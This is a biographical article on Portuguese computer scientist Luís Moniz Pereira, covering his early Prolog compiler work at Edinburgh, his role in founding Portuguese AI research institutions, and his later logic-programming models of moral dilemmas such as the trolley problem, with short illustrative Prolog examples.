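# Luís Moniz Pereira: from early Prolog to machine ethics

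## Education, Edinburgh and early Prolog, to 1978

Luís Moniz Pereira (born in Lisbon in 1947) is a Portuguese computer scientist who worked on one of the first efficient versions of the programming language Prolog and led the development of artificial intelligence research in Portugal. From the mid-2000s he studied moral reasoning and cooperation, including how a machine could make decisions that follow moral principles. He first used logic programming for this work, and then evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread when a population copies the more successful ones.

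### From cybernetics to Edinburgh

Moniz Pereira told the magazine Portugal em Exame (2007) that when he was finishing secondary school in the 1960s, the great frontiers of knowledge were the cosmos, physics, life and the mind, and that the mechanisms of the mind interested him most. This drew him to cybernetics, the science of communication and control in animals and machines. Portugal had no computing degree, so he studied electrical engineering at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. There he joined the Center for Cybernetics Studies, which the professor António Gouvêa Portela had set up in the mid-1960s.

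João Pavão Martins, a later student of Portela's, describes what came next in his chapter of Cortés, Bugarín and Barrué (2024), *The Workshop on the History of Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. Moniz Pereira translated *An Approach to Cybernetics*, by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, into Portuguese. The translation impressed Pask, who invited him to study with him, and in 1974 Moniz Pereira earned a doctorate in cybernetics from Brunel University in London. He already had a post in Portugal at the National Laboratory for Civil Engineering (LNEC). Portugal lies in an earthquake zone, and LNEC owned the most advanced computers in the country because it had to simulate how tremors affect buildings.

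Between submitting and defending his thesis, he took up a research fellowship in the Department of Computational Logic at the University of Edinburgh. Pavão Martins gives the year as 1973, but Academia Europaea's list of his posts, *Luís Moniz Pereira*, gives February 1974. He may have won the fellowship in 1973 and started it in 1974.

If February is right, Pereira arrived just as interest in Prolog was reviving at Edinburgh. Maarten van Emden, then a researcher there, describes the revival in a memoir reproduced in Paul McJones's archive of Prolog documents. He recalled that interest was fading until February 1974, when the doctoral student David Warren returned from Marseille with a new Prolog interpreter on a foot-long box of punched cards. People who had been writing logic programs on paper could now run them, and van Emden called the effect "electrifying". He named "Luís Pereira from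 Lisbon" among the visitors that year who took to Prolog without reservation.

On 25 April 1974 a revolution ended the Portuguese dictatorship. Moniz Pereira told Portugal em Exame that he could have stayed in Edinburgh, but these were times of change and he wanted to build a research team at home. According to Academia Europaea, he was back at LNEC in October 1975.

### How a Prolog program works

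Logic programming means writing a program as facts and rules in logic, from which the computer derives answers. Robert Kowalski, who worked on automated theorem proving at Edinburgh, summed up the idea as "algorithm = logic + control". The logic states what counts as an answer, and the control determines how the computer searches for one. In Prolog the programmer writes the logic and leaves most of the control to a fixed search procedure. Five lines are enough to show it:

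```
parent(ana, rui).
parent(ana, eva).
parent(eva, tom).
parent(eva, lia).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first four lines are facts: Ana is a parent of Rui and Eva, and Eva is a parent of Tom and Lia. The last line is a rule. Capital letters mark variables, the sign `:-` means "if" and the comma between the two conditions means "and". So X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and that Y is a parent of Z. Suppose a user now asks for a grandchild of Ana by typing `?- grandparent(ana, Who).`

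1. Prolog looks for a line whose left-hand side fits the question, and only the rule does. Fitting `grandparent(ana, Who)` to `grandparent(X, Z)` gives X the value `ana` and makes Z and Who two names for one unknown. This matching of patterns, which fills in variables on either side until the two agree, is unification.
2. Two goals now stand in place of the question: `parent(ana, Y)` and `parent(Y, Who)`. Prolog takes the left one first and reads the facts from the top. The first fact fits, with Y as `rui`.
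3. The other goal has become `parent(rui, Who)`. No fact lists a child of Rui, so the goal fails.
4. Prolog backtracks. It cancels the choice of `rui`, goes back to `parent(ana, Y)` and carries on down the list from where it stopped. The second fact fits, with Y as `eva`.
5. The remaining goal is `parent(eva, Who)`, which fits the third fact. The answer is `tom`. If the user wants another, Prolog backtracks again and finds `lia`.

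The same five lines also answer `?- grandparent(Who, tom).`, because nothing in them marks one argument as input and the other as output. The order of the lines affects how Prolog searches but not what the program means. If the first two facts were swapped, Prolog would reach `tom` without trying Rui first.

### The Lisbon group and GEOM

In 1975 a small AI group formed at LNEC around Moniz Pereira, Helder Coelho and Fernando Pereira, a recent mathematics graduate of the University of Lisbon. Coelho had come through Portela's cybernetics centre too. In his retirement lecture, *A Última Lição* (Coelho, 2014), he says he started in AI in 1970, from textbooks and under Moniz Pereira's direction. He also says he helped to create a computing centre at LNEC with a DECsystem-10, an American mainframe. Edinburgh had a machine of the same family, which made it practical for the two places to work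 on one system. Portela kept sending recruits to LNEC. He held reading sessions for undergraduates in his basement on Thursday evenings, and after one on AI in 1975 he suggested that Pavão Martins and a fellow student, Ernesto Morgado, begin with an internship there.

One of the group's first projects was GEOM, a Prolog program that proves theorems of high-school plane geometry. The full account is Coelho and Pereira's *Automated Reasoning in Geometry Theorem Proving with Prolog* (1986). They wanted to find out what Prolog could and could not do, and geometry was a classic test, with problems from earlier provers available for comparison.

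A user gives GEOM the hypotheses, the goal and, optionally, a diagram as coordinates. In one problem, M is the midpoint of side BC of triangle ABC. Perpendiculars from B and C to line AM meet it at D and E, and the task is to prove that BD and EC are equal. GEOM works backwards from the goal, much as in the grandparent query. To show that two segments are equal, it can look for a pair of triangles that contain them, then try to show that the triangles are congruent, and so on until it reaches the hypotheses.

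If the diagram's coordinates show that a subgoal is false in the figure, GEOM drops it without attempting a proof. GEOM also uses the coordinates to look for matching triangles. Given one triangle, it computes where the third corner of a match would have to lie and checks whether the diagram has a point there. But a diagram shows only one case of a theorem, and Coelho and Pereira found that an earlier prover, by Goldstein, relied on its diagram too heavily. In a problem about a rectangle and an outside point B, Goldstein's proof depended on B's position. GEOM added the point where the rectangle's diagonals cross and obtained a proof that holds wherever B lies.

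The test set had 16 problems, all from four earlier authors. Coelho and Pereira put much of their effort into keeping the search small. The congruence of two triangles can be written in 72 ways, so GEOM stores a single standard form. On two of the harder problems the number of possible derivations still exploded, in one case even after Coelho and Pereira left out the rule most responsible. Prolog had made the geometry easy to state, but its fixed search order helped little when there were too many paths to try.

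### Compiling Prolog: the 1977 paper

GEOM needed a faster Prolog, as did other Prolog programs. The Marseille system was an interpreter, which worked through a program's clauses as it ran them. A compiler translates the program into machine instructions beforehand. Warren, Pereira and Pereira described one in *Prolog – The Language and Its Implementation Compared with Lisp*, a paper for a symposium in Rochester, New York, in August 1977. They compared Prolog with Lisp because Lisp was the established language for the symbol processing that AI needed.

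They started from the idea that a Prolog computation is little more than a long series of unifications, each between a goal and the head of a clause (the part to the left of `:-`). The compiler turns each head into instructions for matching it against any goal. It compiles the head because the head's variables are always empty when matching begins, whereas the values in a goal are known only when the program runs.

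Most of those instructions require little computation. The first time a variable appears in a head, matching it is a plain assignment. In `grandparent(X, Z)` both variables are new, so the machine only has to copy two values. A variable that appears only once in the clause needs no code at all. The machine may have to run a full matching routine only when a variable appears a second time in the head. If the head contains a structure, such as a list, and the goal also supplies a structure, the code compares their parts. If the goal supplies an empty variable instead, the code builds the structure and records the assignment on a list called the trail, so that backtracking can undo it.

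The compiler also indexes clauses by their first argument. For `parent(rui, Who)`, which matches none of the four facts, a compiled program doesn't try any of them, and for `parent(eva, Who)` it tries only the two that might match. Indexing also often lets the system detect that a procedure has no more answers and release its working memory at once.

A structure is stored as two pointers, one to a pattern in the program text and one to the current values of the pattern's variables, so making a new structure involves almost no copying. This technique, called structure sharing, came from Robert Boyer and J Moore at Edinburgh by way of Marseille. It suited the DECsystem-10, whose hardware could follow such pointers in a single instruction.

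The tests ran on one DECsystem-10. Compiled Prolog was 15 to 20 times faster than the Marseille interpreter. On simple list operations, such as reversing a list, it ran at 50 to 70 per cent of the speed of compiled Lisp. On symbolic differentiation, which turns a formula into the formula for its derivative, it was 1.1 to 2.6 times faster than Lisp, depending on the formula. It used at most half the working memory of the Marseille system, and about a tenth when running the compiler itself, which was written in Prolog. The tests did not compare its memory use with Lisp's.

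These are small programs chosen by the people who built the system, and the differentiation result is partly due to Prolog having a natural way to write a formula, which pure Lisp must encode as a list. Warren and colleagues thought the comparison was not entirely fair to Prolog, because it tested only a limited part of the language, in the area where Lisp specialised. They also pointed out that Lisp had an advantage because its compilers skipped safety checks that Prolog made. They concluded only that choosing Prolog over pure Lisp need not mean a great loss of speed, and the figures support that. One objection, in an undated reading note from Queen's University, is that the paper leaves open how well Prolog suits large programs. The same note describes it as beyond doubt that the paper helped persuade the Japanese to take Prolog seriously for AI, but gives no evidence.

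Moniz Pereira is the first author of Pereira, Pereira and Warren (1978), *User's Guide to DECsystem-10 Prolog*, and the 1977 paper had listed a forthcoming version under his name alone. The guide runs to some 60 pages and assumes no knowledge of logic. It gives every rule two readings, one as a statement, "P is true if Q and R and S are true", and one as an instruction, "To satisfy goal P, satisfy goals Q, R and S." It then covers tracing a program, saving it, the built-in procedures and a set of worked examples. It notes that compiled code runs 10 to 20 times faster, but advises newcomers to begin with the interpreter and compile only programs that they have tested well and mean to use a lot. The guide is dated September 1978, the month in which Moniz Pereira left LNEC for a post at NOVA University Lisbon.

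### Was he a founder of logic programming?

In 1997 the Association of Logic Programming named fifteen researchers, including Moniz Pereira, "Founders of Logic Programming" for their pioneering work, though it is less obvious what he founded.

Moniz Pereira did not invent Prolog. Colmerauer and Roussel (1992), in *The birth of Prolog*, trace it to a Marseille project on conversing with a computer in French. The first system ran in the autumn of 1972 and a second followed in 1973, before he had seen either. Their history does not mention him, but it stops at the end of 1975 and so could hardly cover the Lisbon work. Kowalski (2024), in *The Marseille-Edinburgh Connection*, says the idea of programming in logic came out of his exchanges with Alain Colmerauer in 1971 and 1972, and that he cannot separate their two contributions. He names "Luis Pereira from Lisbon" among several visitors whom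 the idea attracted. The 1977 paper disclaims any original contribution to the design of the language.

In his doctoral thesis, *Applied Logic*, Warren (1977) said that he himself had designed the abstract machine on which the method rests and written the compiler and its basic supporting routines, and that Fernando Pereira had built the garbage collector, which recovers unused memory. The rest of the system consisted chiefly of built-in procedures and the connection to the computer's operating system. Warren left this work out of the thesis because it involved no principles peculiar to Prolog, but he said that it took a major part of the total hours and that Luís Moniz Pereira and Fernando Pereira did a large portion of it.

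It is hard to say how much of that portion was Moniz Pereira's work. A list of the system's modules from about June 1978, which Warren describes in the McJones archive, credits each one to Warren or Fernando Pereira and does not mention Luís. He may have written earlier code that the others replaced, or worked mainly on design, testing and the manual. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) credits both men at LNEC with major contributions to the complete system, without specifying what each contributed.

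The evidence for Pereira's contribution is strongest on documentation and on spreading the language. Körner and colleagues count the guide, with its many examples, among the reasons for the system's popularity. Pavão Martins writes that Luís and Fernando played a pivotal role in making Prolog known internationally and that they published the first paper on it in English. The claim about the first paper is too broad, since the 1977 paper cites a 1976 report in English by Maurice Bruynooghe on a Prolog interpreter, but it may hold for conference papers.

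The association's list of founders includes Bruynooghe and Péter Szeredi, who wrote early Prolog systems in Leuven and Budapest, but not Philippe Roussel, who programmed the first one and named the language. The title of founder went to people who established the field in several countries, and Moniz Pereira earned it in that sense. It does not mean that he invented Prolog, which came from Marseille, or wrote its first compiler, which was Warren's work.

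## Building AI research in Portugal, and honours, from 1978

Moniz Pereira joined NOVA University Lisbon as an assistant professor in September 1978, giving up access to the best computers in the country. NOVA was starting a two-year computer science course for students who had finished three years of another degree. Pavão Martins, in his chapter in Cortés and colleagues, calls it the first computer science degree in Portugal. But NOVA had no computer for him. He told Portugal em Exame that he was starting again from the beginning, and that the physics department let him spend some nights on its machine, which was nothing special.

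### Research in exchange for computers

Pereira said that for many years he signed research contracts with foreign firms such as IBM, Digital and Apple and asked for equipment in return, because it was far too expensive to buy. An undated clipping from O Jornal, *Universidade Nova investiga inteligência artificial*, describes one such deal with the American computer maker Sperry. Sperry gave his group six networked PCs, two printers and software. In return, the group was to develop a Prolog programming environment on this equipment and help Sperry hold AI seminars.

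In an interview with the magazine Cérebro, *É preciso que o Ministerio da Educação invista no país* (1982), Moniz Pereira listed the group's members as himself, three engineers working on doctorates (António Porto, Eugénio Oliveira and Miguel Filgueiras) and, until shortly before, Paul Sabatier from France. By late 1982 the group had won contracts worth 7,200 contos in two years (7.2 million escudos, or about 36,000 euros at the rate used when Portugal later adopted the euro). One contract was for a system to help the national research board plan research around economic goals. He was also negotiating with Digital and the American research institute SRI to turn Digital's VAX computers into complete Prolog systems.

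He thought that a university should use such contracts to build things that had only just become possible, and leave routine jobs to software firms. He also needed the money, since the education ministry was paying for less and less research. He was most concerned about keeping trained researchers in Portugal. The country no longer had to send every doctoral student in computing abroad, and he wanted the ministry to spend at home most of what it saved on foreign scholarships. Otherwise, students trained abroad would be tempted to stay there, and those trained at home would be tempted to leave. Portugal would in effect be subsidising foreign industry, then buying back technology its own people had helped produce.

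Pereira himself nearly left Portugal in 1984, when IBM invited him to do research in the United States. European support programmes were beginning to appear, and he and some colleagues went to discuss projects with José Veiga Simão, the minister of industry. Pereira told Portugal em Exame that the minister suddenly asked him how much money he wanted to stay. He had been expecting something like this and said 165,000 euros. Veiga Simão banged his fist on the table and said that artificial intelligence was staying in Portugal.

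This is his own account, given 23 years later, and he didn't explain how the money reached him. The euro did not exist in 1984, so he must have converted the figure, which corresponds to roughly 33,000 contos. That is more than four times the contract income he had reported in 1982, though inflation accounts for some of the difference.

### The newsletter and the Algarve workshop

The Lisbon group also did much to connect logic programming researchers internationally. In July 1980, participants at the first Logic Programming Workshop, in Debrecen, Hungary, decided to start a newsletter and appointed Moniz Pereira as editor. The first issue of Universidade Nova de Lisboa's *Logic Programming Newsletter* appeared in spring 1981. In his foreword he asked every research group to choose a representative who would send in local news and press colleagues for contributions. He wanted abstracts, sample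 programs, job openings, descriptions of grant proposals, and debates on questions such as which syntax Prolog should have. The newsletter was free thanks to the national research board, and he asked readers not to request a copy if they could easily borrow one.

Logic programmers had planned to publish the *Logic programming newsletter* at least twice a year. The Computer History Museum's catalogue lists five issues from spring 1981 to winter 1983/84, slightly fewer than planned. Pereira, the editor, told Cérebro in 1982 that it had 500 subscribers and was the only international publication on logic programming. Interest was growing because the Japanese computer industry had just chosen Prolog as the basis for its planned "fifth generation" of machines.

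In the same interview he said that the next workshop would be in Portugal. It was held at Praia da Falésia in the Algarve from 26 June to 1 July 1983, and dblp's *LPW 1983* lists Moniz Pereira, Porto, Filgueiras and Luís Monteiro as editors of the proceedings. The Association for Logic Programming's *Some More History* (2020) gives the length of the proceedings as 630 pages and lists Moniz Pereira as organiser of the sixth International Conference on Logic Programming in 1989.

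### ORBI, an expert system for land planning

The group's best-known product from these years was ORBI, which it built for the State Secretariat for the Environment. ORBI was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. It gave advice on the natural resources of a region and on what the land was suited to. A planner could type a question in ordinary Portuguese. An invented example, much simpler than the real rules, shows how this works:

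```
suits(Area, forestry) :- soil(Area, thin), slope(Area, steep).
soil(north_ridge, thin).
slope(north_ridge, steep).
```

1. The planner asks, in Portuguese, which areas suit forestry. A grammar, itself part of the program, analyses the sentence and turns it into a logical expression, here `?- suits(Area, forestry).`
2. Prolog searches for an answer as in the grandparent example and arrives at `north_ridge`.
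3. The program gives the answer along with the reasoning behind it: the north ridge suits forestry because its soil is thin and its slope is steep.

The grammar took the most work. Moniz Pereira said it was complex but that the group could adapt it to another subject with few changes. The planning system for the research board also accepted questions in Portuguese. New knowledge was added as new rules, without reprogramming.

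Oliveira describes how ORBI worked in *Developing Expert Systems Builders in Logic Programming*, a paper on its successor. ORBI was written entirely in Prolog and ran on a PDP-11/23, a small minicomputer. Experts who were not programmers entered and changed the rules themselves. Its interpreter dealt first with the parts of a rule that had only one possible answer and put off those that opened up several paths. This partly solved the search problem that had troubled GEOM, the geometry prover.

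Oliveira criticised most expert systems of the time for being tied to one field and hard for experts to change without a computer scientist. He therefore began a kit for building such systems in any field, with medicine as his example. The kit records each step it proves, so it can show at the end which conclusions came from the user's answers, which from stored facts and which from rules. When he wrote, the kit was still partly under development and could not yet handle ordinary language.

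Pavão Martins describes ORBI as the system that Oliveira developed in his doctoral thesis, under Moniz Pereira's supervision. But the first paper on it, *ORBI* (1982), is by Pereira, Sabatier and Oliveira, so the system is best regarded as the work of all three. The environment secretariat bought it, but neither Oliveira's paper nor the 1982 interview covers how much planners used it or how good its advice was.

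### APPIA and the other founders

In the mid-1980s AI spread to universities in Porto, Coimbra, Minho and elsewhere in Lisbon, and its researchers needed a common body. Moniz Pereira took the initiative in creating the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence (APPIA) and was its founding president. The association almost certainly dates from 1984. Ventura, in *Four Decades of AI in Portugal*, gives the date as 31 July 1984, and EurAI's *Portuguese Artificial Intelligence Society (APPIA)*, Pavão Martins and a biography of Moniz Pereira that APPIA circulated in 2021 give the same year. His CV at Academia Europaea and the magazine Portugal em Exame give 1983. According to the magazine, he gave impetus to the association's birth that year, so he may have started organising it then.

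APPIA held its first conference, EPIA, in Porto in 1985 and added a school of advanced AI in 1988. Ventura reports that submissions to EPIA grew from about 50 at the start to between 150 and 200 by the mid-2010s, when reviewers accepted about 30 per cent. APPIA had 620 active members at that time.

Portuguese journalists have called Moniz Pereira the father of AI in Portugal. When Curto asked him about this in *Não há um movimento terrorista gerido por computadores* (2005), he laughed and accepted some "blame" for having perhaps been the first to talk about AI in the country. Pavão Martins's history profiles eleven pioneers, including Moniz Pereira. Moniz Pereira supervised the doctorates of four of the other ten: Coelho (jointly with David Warren), Porto, Oliveira and Filgueiras. Pavão Martins and Ernesto Morgado started in the LNEC group before going to Buffalo, New York, for their doctorates.

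The remaining four came to the field by other routes. Pavel Brazdil and Luís Damas trained at Edinburgh, and José Maia Neves at Heriot-Watt University, also in Scotland. Ernesto Costa studied in Paris and took his doctorate at Coimbra. Brazdil set up an AI laboratory in Porto and did early work on metalearning, which uses experience of past problems to choose a learning method for a new one. Costa founded the AI group at Coimbra. Pavão Martins and Morgado founded SISCOG, the country's first AI company, in 1986. Its software plans trains and crews for railways in Europe and North America. Costa, Pavão Martins and Morgado also brought in Lisp, so Portuguese AI research never relied only on Prolog.

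So Moniz Pereira helped train six of the ten, and the title of father is fair if it means that he came first and taught many of the others, not that the rest of the field descends from him. Pavão Martins belongs to the group he describes, and several of its members, including Moniz Pereira, commented on his text, so he is not a neutral source. But the doctorates and posts behind this count are matters of record.

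### From an AI group to CENTRIA and NOVA LINCS

Moniz Pereira became associate professor in September 1980 and full professor in September 1985, according to Academia Europaea. A newspaper clipping from about 1988, Expresso's *Nova dinâmica, mais ambição*, reports that he had proposed a research centre and was now its director. The university would run it with UNINOVA, a technology institute on the same campus. He argued that Portuguese AI researchers were too scattered. They hardly talked to one another, small groups bought equipment separately, and none was large enough to become excellent. He said researchers had to work in the same place, and he wanted a single laboratory because several centres might never reach the necessary size.

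By then the Gulbenkian Foundation, a large private foundation in Lisbon, had put 10,000 contos into the centre. The European Community was financing a logic programming project called ALPES with 100,000 contos, almost fourteen times what the group had earned from contracts in the two years to 1982.

*Portugal em Exame* dates the centre's foundation to the late 1980s, which fits the clipping. Pavão Martins says that Moniz Pereira helped to establish CENTRIA, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence, in 1991. According to CENTRIA's website, it was active from 1998. According to its *1998 Report of Activities* (1999), the centre formally applied to the national science foundation in 1997 and treated 1998 as its first year of activity. Probably one group gained more formal status in stages. The late 1980s are the best date for the first centre, and 1998 is the best date for CENTRIA as a recognised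 research unit. The basis for 1991 is unclear.

In 1998 CENTRIA had 22 doctoral students and five areas of research, from logic programming to cognitive science. Its advisers included Robert Kowalski and Fernando Pereira, both of whom Moniz Pereira had known since the 1970s. An external panel rated the centre "Very Good" that July, but CENTRIA's members didn't receive the rating and recommendations until the last week of December. CENTRIA also ran a master's course in applied AI with the University of Évora. Moniz Pereira had hoped for a master's in AI about ten years earlier, at the time of the Expresso article.

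He was head of the computer science department from 1992 to 1996, and American colleagues used to ask him how he could run a department when he had no influence over anyone's pay. He told Portugal em Exame in 2007 that Portuguese universities paid people the same whether they did their jobs well or badly, and that he wanted this to change. At CENTRIA he had some control over money. CENTRIA's *1999 Report of Activities* (2000) describes rules for sharing running funds among members according to the number and type of their publications. Total publications rose by 40 per cent in 1999 and journal articles went from two to seven, though one year's figures are not enough to establish that the rules were the cause. But the centre's work in cognitive science was slow to get going, and three researchers with doctorates left the area of soft computing, which covers methods such as neural networks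 and fuzzy logic.

At the end of 1999 the members re-elected him as director for three years. The directors of the faculty's 14 research centres also chose him as president of a new council, which he had proposed so that the centres would have a say in university policy.

In January 2015 CENTRIA merged with CITI, the department's other research centre, to form NOVA LINCS, which left AI without a centre of its own at NOVA. Pavão Martins wrongly dates the merger to 2008. According to CENTRIA's own site, the centre operated until the end of 2014 and merged the following month, and the research portal of Universidade Nova de Lisboa lists CITI as closing on 31 December 2014. Informatics Europe lists the new laboratory's four research groups as computer systems, knowledge-based systems, multimodal systems and software systems.

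The single national laboratory never came about. When Portugal em Exame asked him in 2007 which project he had always wanted to carry out in Portugal but had never managed to, he said he was still trying. He wanted the country's AI researchers to work together more closely, through APPIA.

### The students and the national count

His students spread much of what he built. Pavão Martins lists 20 people who completed doctorates under Pereira between 1980 and 2019. Oliveira took AI and robotics to the engineering faculty in Porto, where he supervised 22 doctorates. Filgueiras helped to found a computer science degree and later a department at Porto's faculty of sciences, where António Porto joined him in 2008 after three decades at NOVA. José Alferes (1993) and Salvador Abreu (1994) moved to Évora and co-founded its computer science department. Coelho, the first of the 20, supervised 28 doctorates,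 most of them as a professor in Lisbon.

The list has Porto finishing his doctorate in 1982, but the profile of Porto a few pages later gives 1984. The later year must be right, or nearly so, because Moniz Pereira still described Porto as a doctoral student in the autumn of 1982, and because Pavão Martins credits Oliveira, who finished in 1984, with the first AI doctorate in Portugal.

Later students often came from abroad or made careers there. Michael Schroeder (1998) went to Dresden to head its biotechnology centre, and João Alcântara (2008) went to the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil. The Anh Han (2012) became a professor at Teesside University in England, and Ari Saptawijaya (2015) at the University of Indonesia. Han and Saptawijaya worked with Moniz Pereira on his later research into cooperation and machine ethics.

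For the country as a whole, Pavão Martins counted 245 AI doctorates from 1987 to 2021, 222 of them completed in Portugal. In 1982 Moniz Pereira had been pleading for money to train people at home, and by this measure Portugal could now do so. The count is Pavão Martins's own and starts too late to include the first students at NOVA. It also shows how much the subject had changed. More than half of the researchers had published on software agents (programs that act with some independence), followed by machine learning and data analysis. Some still worked on logic programming, but it was no longer dominant.

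Keeping researchers was harder than training them. Moniz Pereira told Curto in 2005 that NOVA could offer young researchers grants but not contracts. Two years later he said that Portugal was producing 700 to 800 PhDs a year, in all subjects, and that companies were not hiring them, so many left and did not come back. He had given a similar warning in 1982.

### Retirement and honours

He took early retirement in December 2008 but continued his research. Sources also disagree about when he became professor emeritus. Academia Europaea gives 2021 and Pavão Martins 2022, while NOVA LINCS already called him emeritus in July 2019, in *Luís Moniz Pereira awarded the National Science Merit Award 2019* (2019). His own messages to APPIA's mailing list show that it was 2021. That spring, in a post published with *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality* (Pereira, 2021), he wrote that the proposal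 to give him the title had the unanimous support of the university's directors and lacked only the Rector's order. By 13 November he was circulating the department's announcement, in *Atribuição do título de Professor Emérito ao Professor Luís Moniz Pereira* (Pereira, 2021). NOVA gives the title, as an exception, to retired full professors whose contribution it considers especially important.

His earliest major honour was the Gulbenkian Foundation's 1984 award in the "logic-deductive sciences", which Pavão Martins says he shared with Oliveira for ORBI. He received the Boa Esperança ("Good Hope") prize in 1994, or 1995 according to Curto. Academia Europaea describes this prize as the Portuguese government's highest award in science.

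In 2001 he became a fellow of the European association for AI, then called ECCAI and now EurAI. He was the first of the four Portuguese fellows Ventura names, followed by Coelho (2002), Brazdil (2008) and Alferes (2012). Two of those three were his former students. The Technical University of Dresden made him an honorary doctor of engineering in 2006.

In July 2019 the prime minister presented Pereira with the National Medal of Scientific Merit, which recognises exceptional contributions to science or scientific culture in Portugal. He received it for his work in AI, and NOVA LINCS drew attention to his part in founding APPIA as well as his research. Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars, elected him to its informatics section in 2023. *Luis Moniz Pereira* (2024), a profile from his university, Universidade Nova de Lisboa, still describes him as a working AI researcher, and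 his CV at Academia Europaea lists him as emeritus professor and a continuing member of NOVA LINCS.

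## From logic programming to moral reasoning, 1979 to 2016

While building these institutions, Moniz Pereira also worked on a limitation of plain Prolog rules. In the grandparent program, a new fact can add answers but never remove one. People, by contrast, draw conclusions from incomplete knowledge and give them up when they learn more, which logicians call non-monotonic reasoning. The methods he helped develop for this kind of reasoning later became the basis of his work on ethics.

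### Rules with exceptions

Birds fly, unless something shows that they don't. Three lines express this:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not -flies(X).
-flies(X) :- penguin(X).
bird(tweety).
```

The minus sign marks explicit negation, so `-flies(tweety)` holds only if the program can prove that Tweety does not fly. `not` marks default negation, which succeeds whenever a proof is missing. The top line therefore means that X flies if X is a bird and there is no proof that X doesn't fly. Nothing in the program makes Tweety a penguin, so it concludes that Tweety flies. If the user adds the fact `penguin(tweety)`, the program can prove `-flies(tweety)` and no longer concludes that Tweety flies.

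Ordinary Prolog has a form of default negation but no explicit negation. A robot that is allowed to give a patient penicillin if `not allergic(patient)` will give it to anyone whose medical record is blank, which could be dangerous. If the rule instead requires `-allergic(patient)`, the robot needs evidence that the patient is not allergic, such as a negative test. In 1995 José Alferes, Carlos Damásio and Moniz Pereira published a system for reasoning with both kinds of negation. Academia Europaea lists the paper among Moniz Pereira's most cited older work.

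New information can also contradict what a program already contains. Suppose the zoo made a mistake and Tweety is not a penguin. The user adds the update `not penguin(tweety)`, which conflicts with the earlier fact. In 2000 Moniz Pereira, Alferes and three colleagues published a method for such updates, in which newer rules override only the older ones they conflict with. The updated program again implies that Tweety flies, and nobody has to edit the old one.

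Moral rules have exceptions. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) give this as a reason non-monotonic logic suits machine ethics.

The other ingredient was abduction, which is reasoning from an observation or goal to assumptions that would explain it or bring it about. If someone reports that Tweety can't fly, a program can assume that Tweety is a penguin. The programmer lists the permitted assumptions, called abducibles, and adds integrity constraints, which forbid certain combinations. In 2004, Alferes, Moniz Pereira and Terrance Swift published a method for abduction that stores answers so the system doesn't have to recompute them. Abduction can also be used for planning. If the abducibles are actions, the program finds actions that would achieve a goal.

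### Prospective logic programming

In 2006 Gonçalo Lopes and Moniz Pereira presented ACORDA, a system that combines abduction with updates and preferences. They called the method prospective logic programming, because the program looks ahead at possible futures before it chooses. It works in four steps:

1. The program generates the actions open to it, each as an assumption.
2. It derives the consequences of each action from its rules.
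3. It discards every scenario that breaks a fixed constraint.
4. It ranks the remaining scenarios, for example by counting deaths, and keeps the best.

If a constraint concerns only the action itself, the program can discard the action before working out its consequences. If the program lacks the information to rank two scenarios, it can query an outside source, such as a sensor or another program. It then repeats the cycle, because the answer may have added or ruled out options.

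### His reasons for turning to ethics

None of these steps is specific to ethics. Moniz Pereira applied them to it with Ari Saptawijaya, an Indonesian computer scientist with a master's degree in computational logic from Dresden. Their February 2009 summary, *Computational Modelling of Morality*, gave two reasons for the work. A computer model could help people understand morality, and perhaps teach it to children. Machines that act on our behalf, for instance in health care, would also need to make moral decisions.

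Moniz Pereira repeated both reasons in later interviews. In Expresso's *As máquinas estão cada vez mais humanas* (2016), he said that adults act ethically without quite knowing how, much as children speak before they know any grammar, and that building an ethical machine forces us to examine ourselves. *Should I kill or rather not?* (Pereira, 2018) gives the example of a nursing home robot that may hand out pills only with a doctor's approval. When a resident has a terrible headache and no doctor is available, the robot must either let him suffer or make an exception.

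The rest of the explanation for his turn to machine ethics is inference. By 2006 Moniz Pereira had tools for handling exceptions, updates, abduction and preferences, all of which are needed to reason about moral dilemmas. Researchers had held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005, and psychologists had been collecting people's judgments on a standard set of dilemmas, so he had a community to join and data to test a program against. Retirement can't explain the change, because his first paper on the subject came out in 2007, before he retired.

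### The trolley programs

In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007), Pereira and Saptawijaya used the trolley problem, a family of dilemmas that began with the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the bystander case, Hank can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, Ian can stop it by pushing a heavy man into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man.

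The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation. It permits a harm that someone foresees as a side effect of doing greater good, but forbids harm as an intended means to that good. The man on the side track plays no part in saving the five, who would be just as safe if he weren't there. On the footbridge, the man's body is what stops the trolley. A simplified version of the program looks like this:

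```
end(saved, ni_kill(1)) :- throw_switch.
end(saved, i_kill(1)) :- push(X), heavy(X), human(X).
end(saved, ni_kill(0)) :- push(X), heavy(X), object(X).
false :- end(saved, i_kill(N)).
```

The label `i_kill` stands for intentional killing and `ni_kill` for its absence. The last line expresses the doctrine as an integrity constraint, which rules out any scenario that saves the five through an intentional killing.

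Hank can watch or throw the switch. Neither action breaks the constraint, so the program compares five deaths with one and chooses throwing the switch. Ian can watch or push a man. Pushing him leads to `i_kill(1)`, so the constraint rules it out before the program counts deaths. The program would therefore choose watching even if there were five hundred people on the track.

Pereira and Saptawijaya programmed six cases and compared the results with a summary of human judgments by the legal scholar John Mikhail.

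| Case | How the five could be saved | Most people's judgment | The program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Divert the trolley to a side track where a man is standing | Permissible | Divert |
| Footbridge | Push a heavy man into its path | Impermissible | Watch, or push a rock if there is one |
| Loop track | Divert it onto a loop, where a heavy man's body slows it | Impermissible | Watch, or divert it towards a rock if there is one |
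| Man in front | Divert it towards a heavy object with a man in front of it | Permissible | Divert |
| Drop man | Drop a heavy man from a bridge by throwing a switch | Impermissible | Watch |
| Collapse bridge | Collapse a footbridge with a man on it | Permissible | Collapse the bridge |

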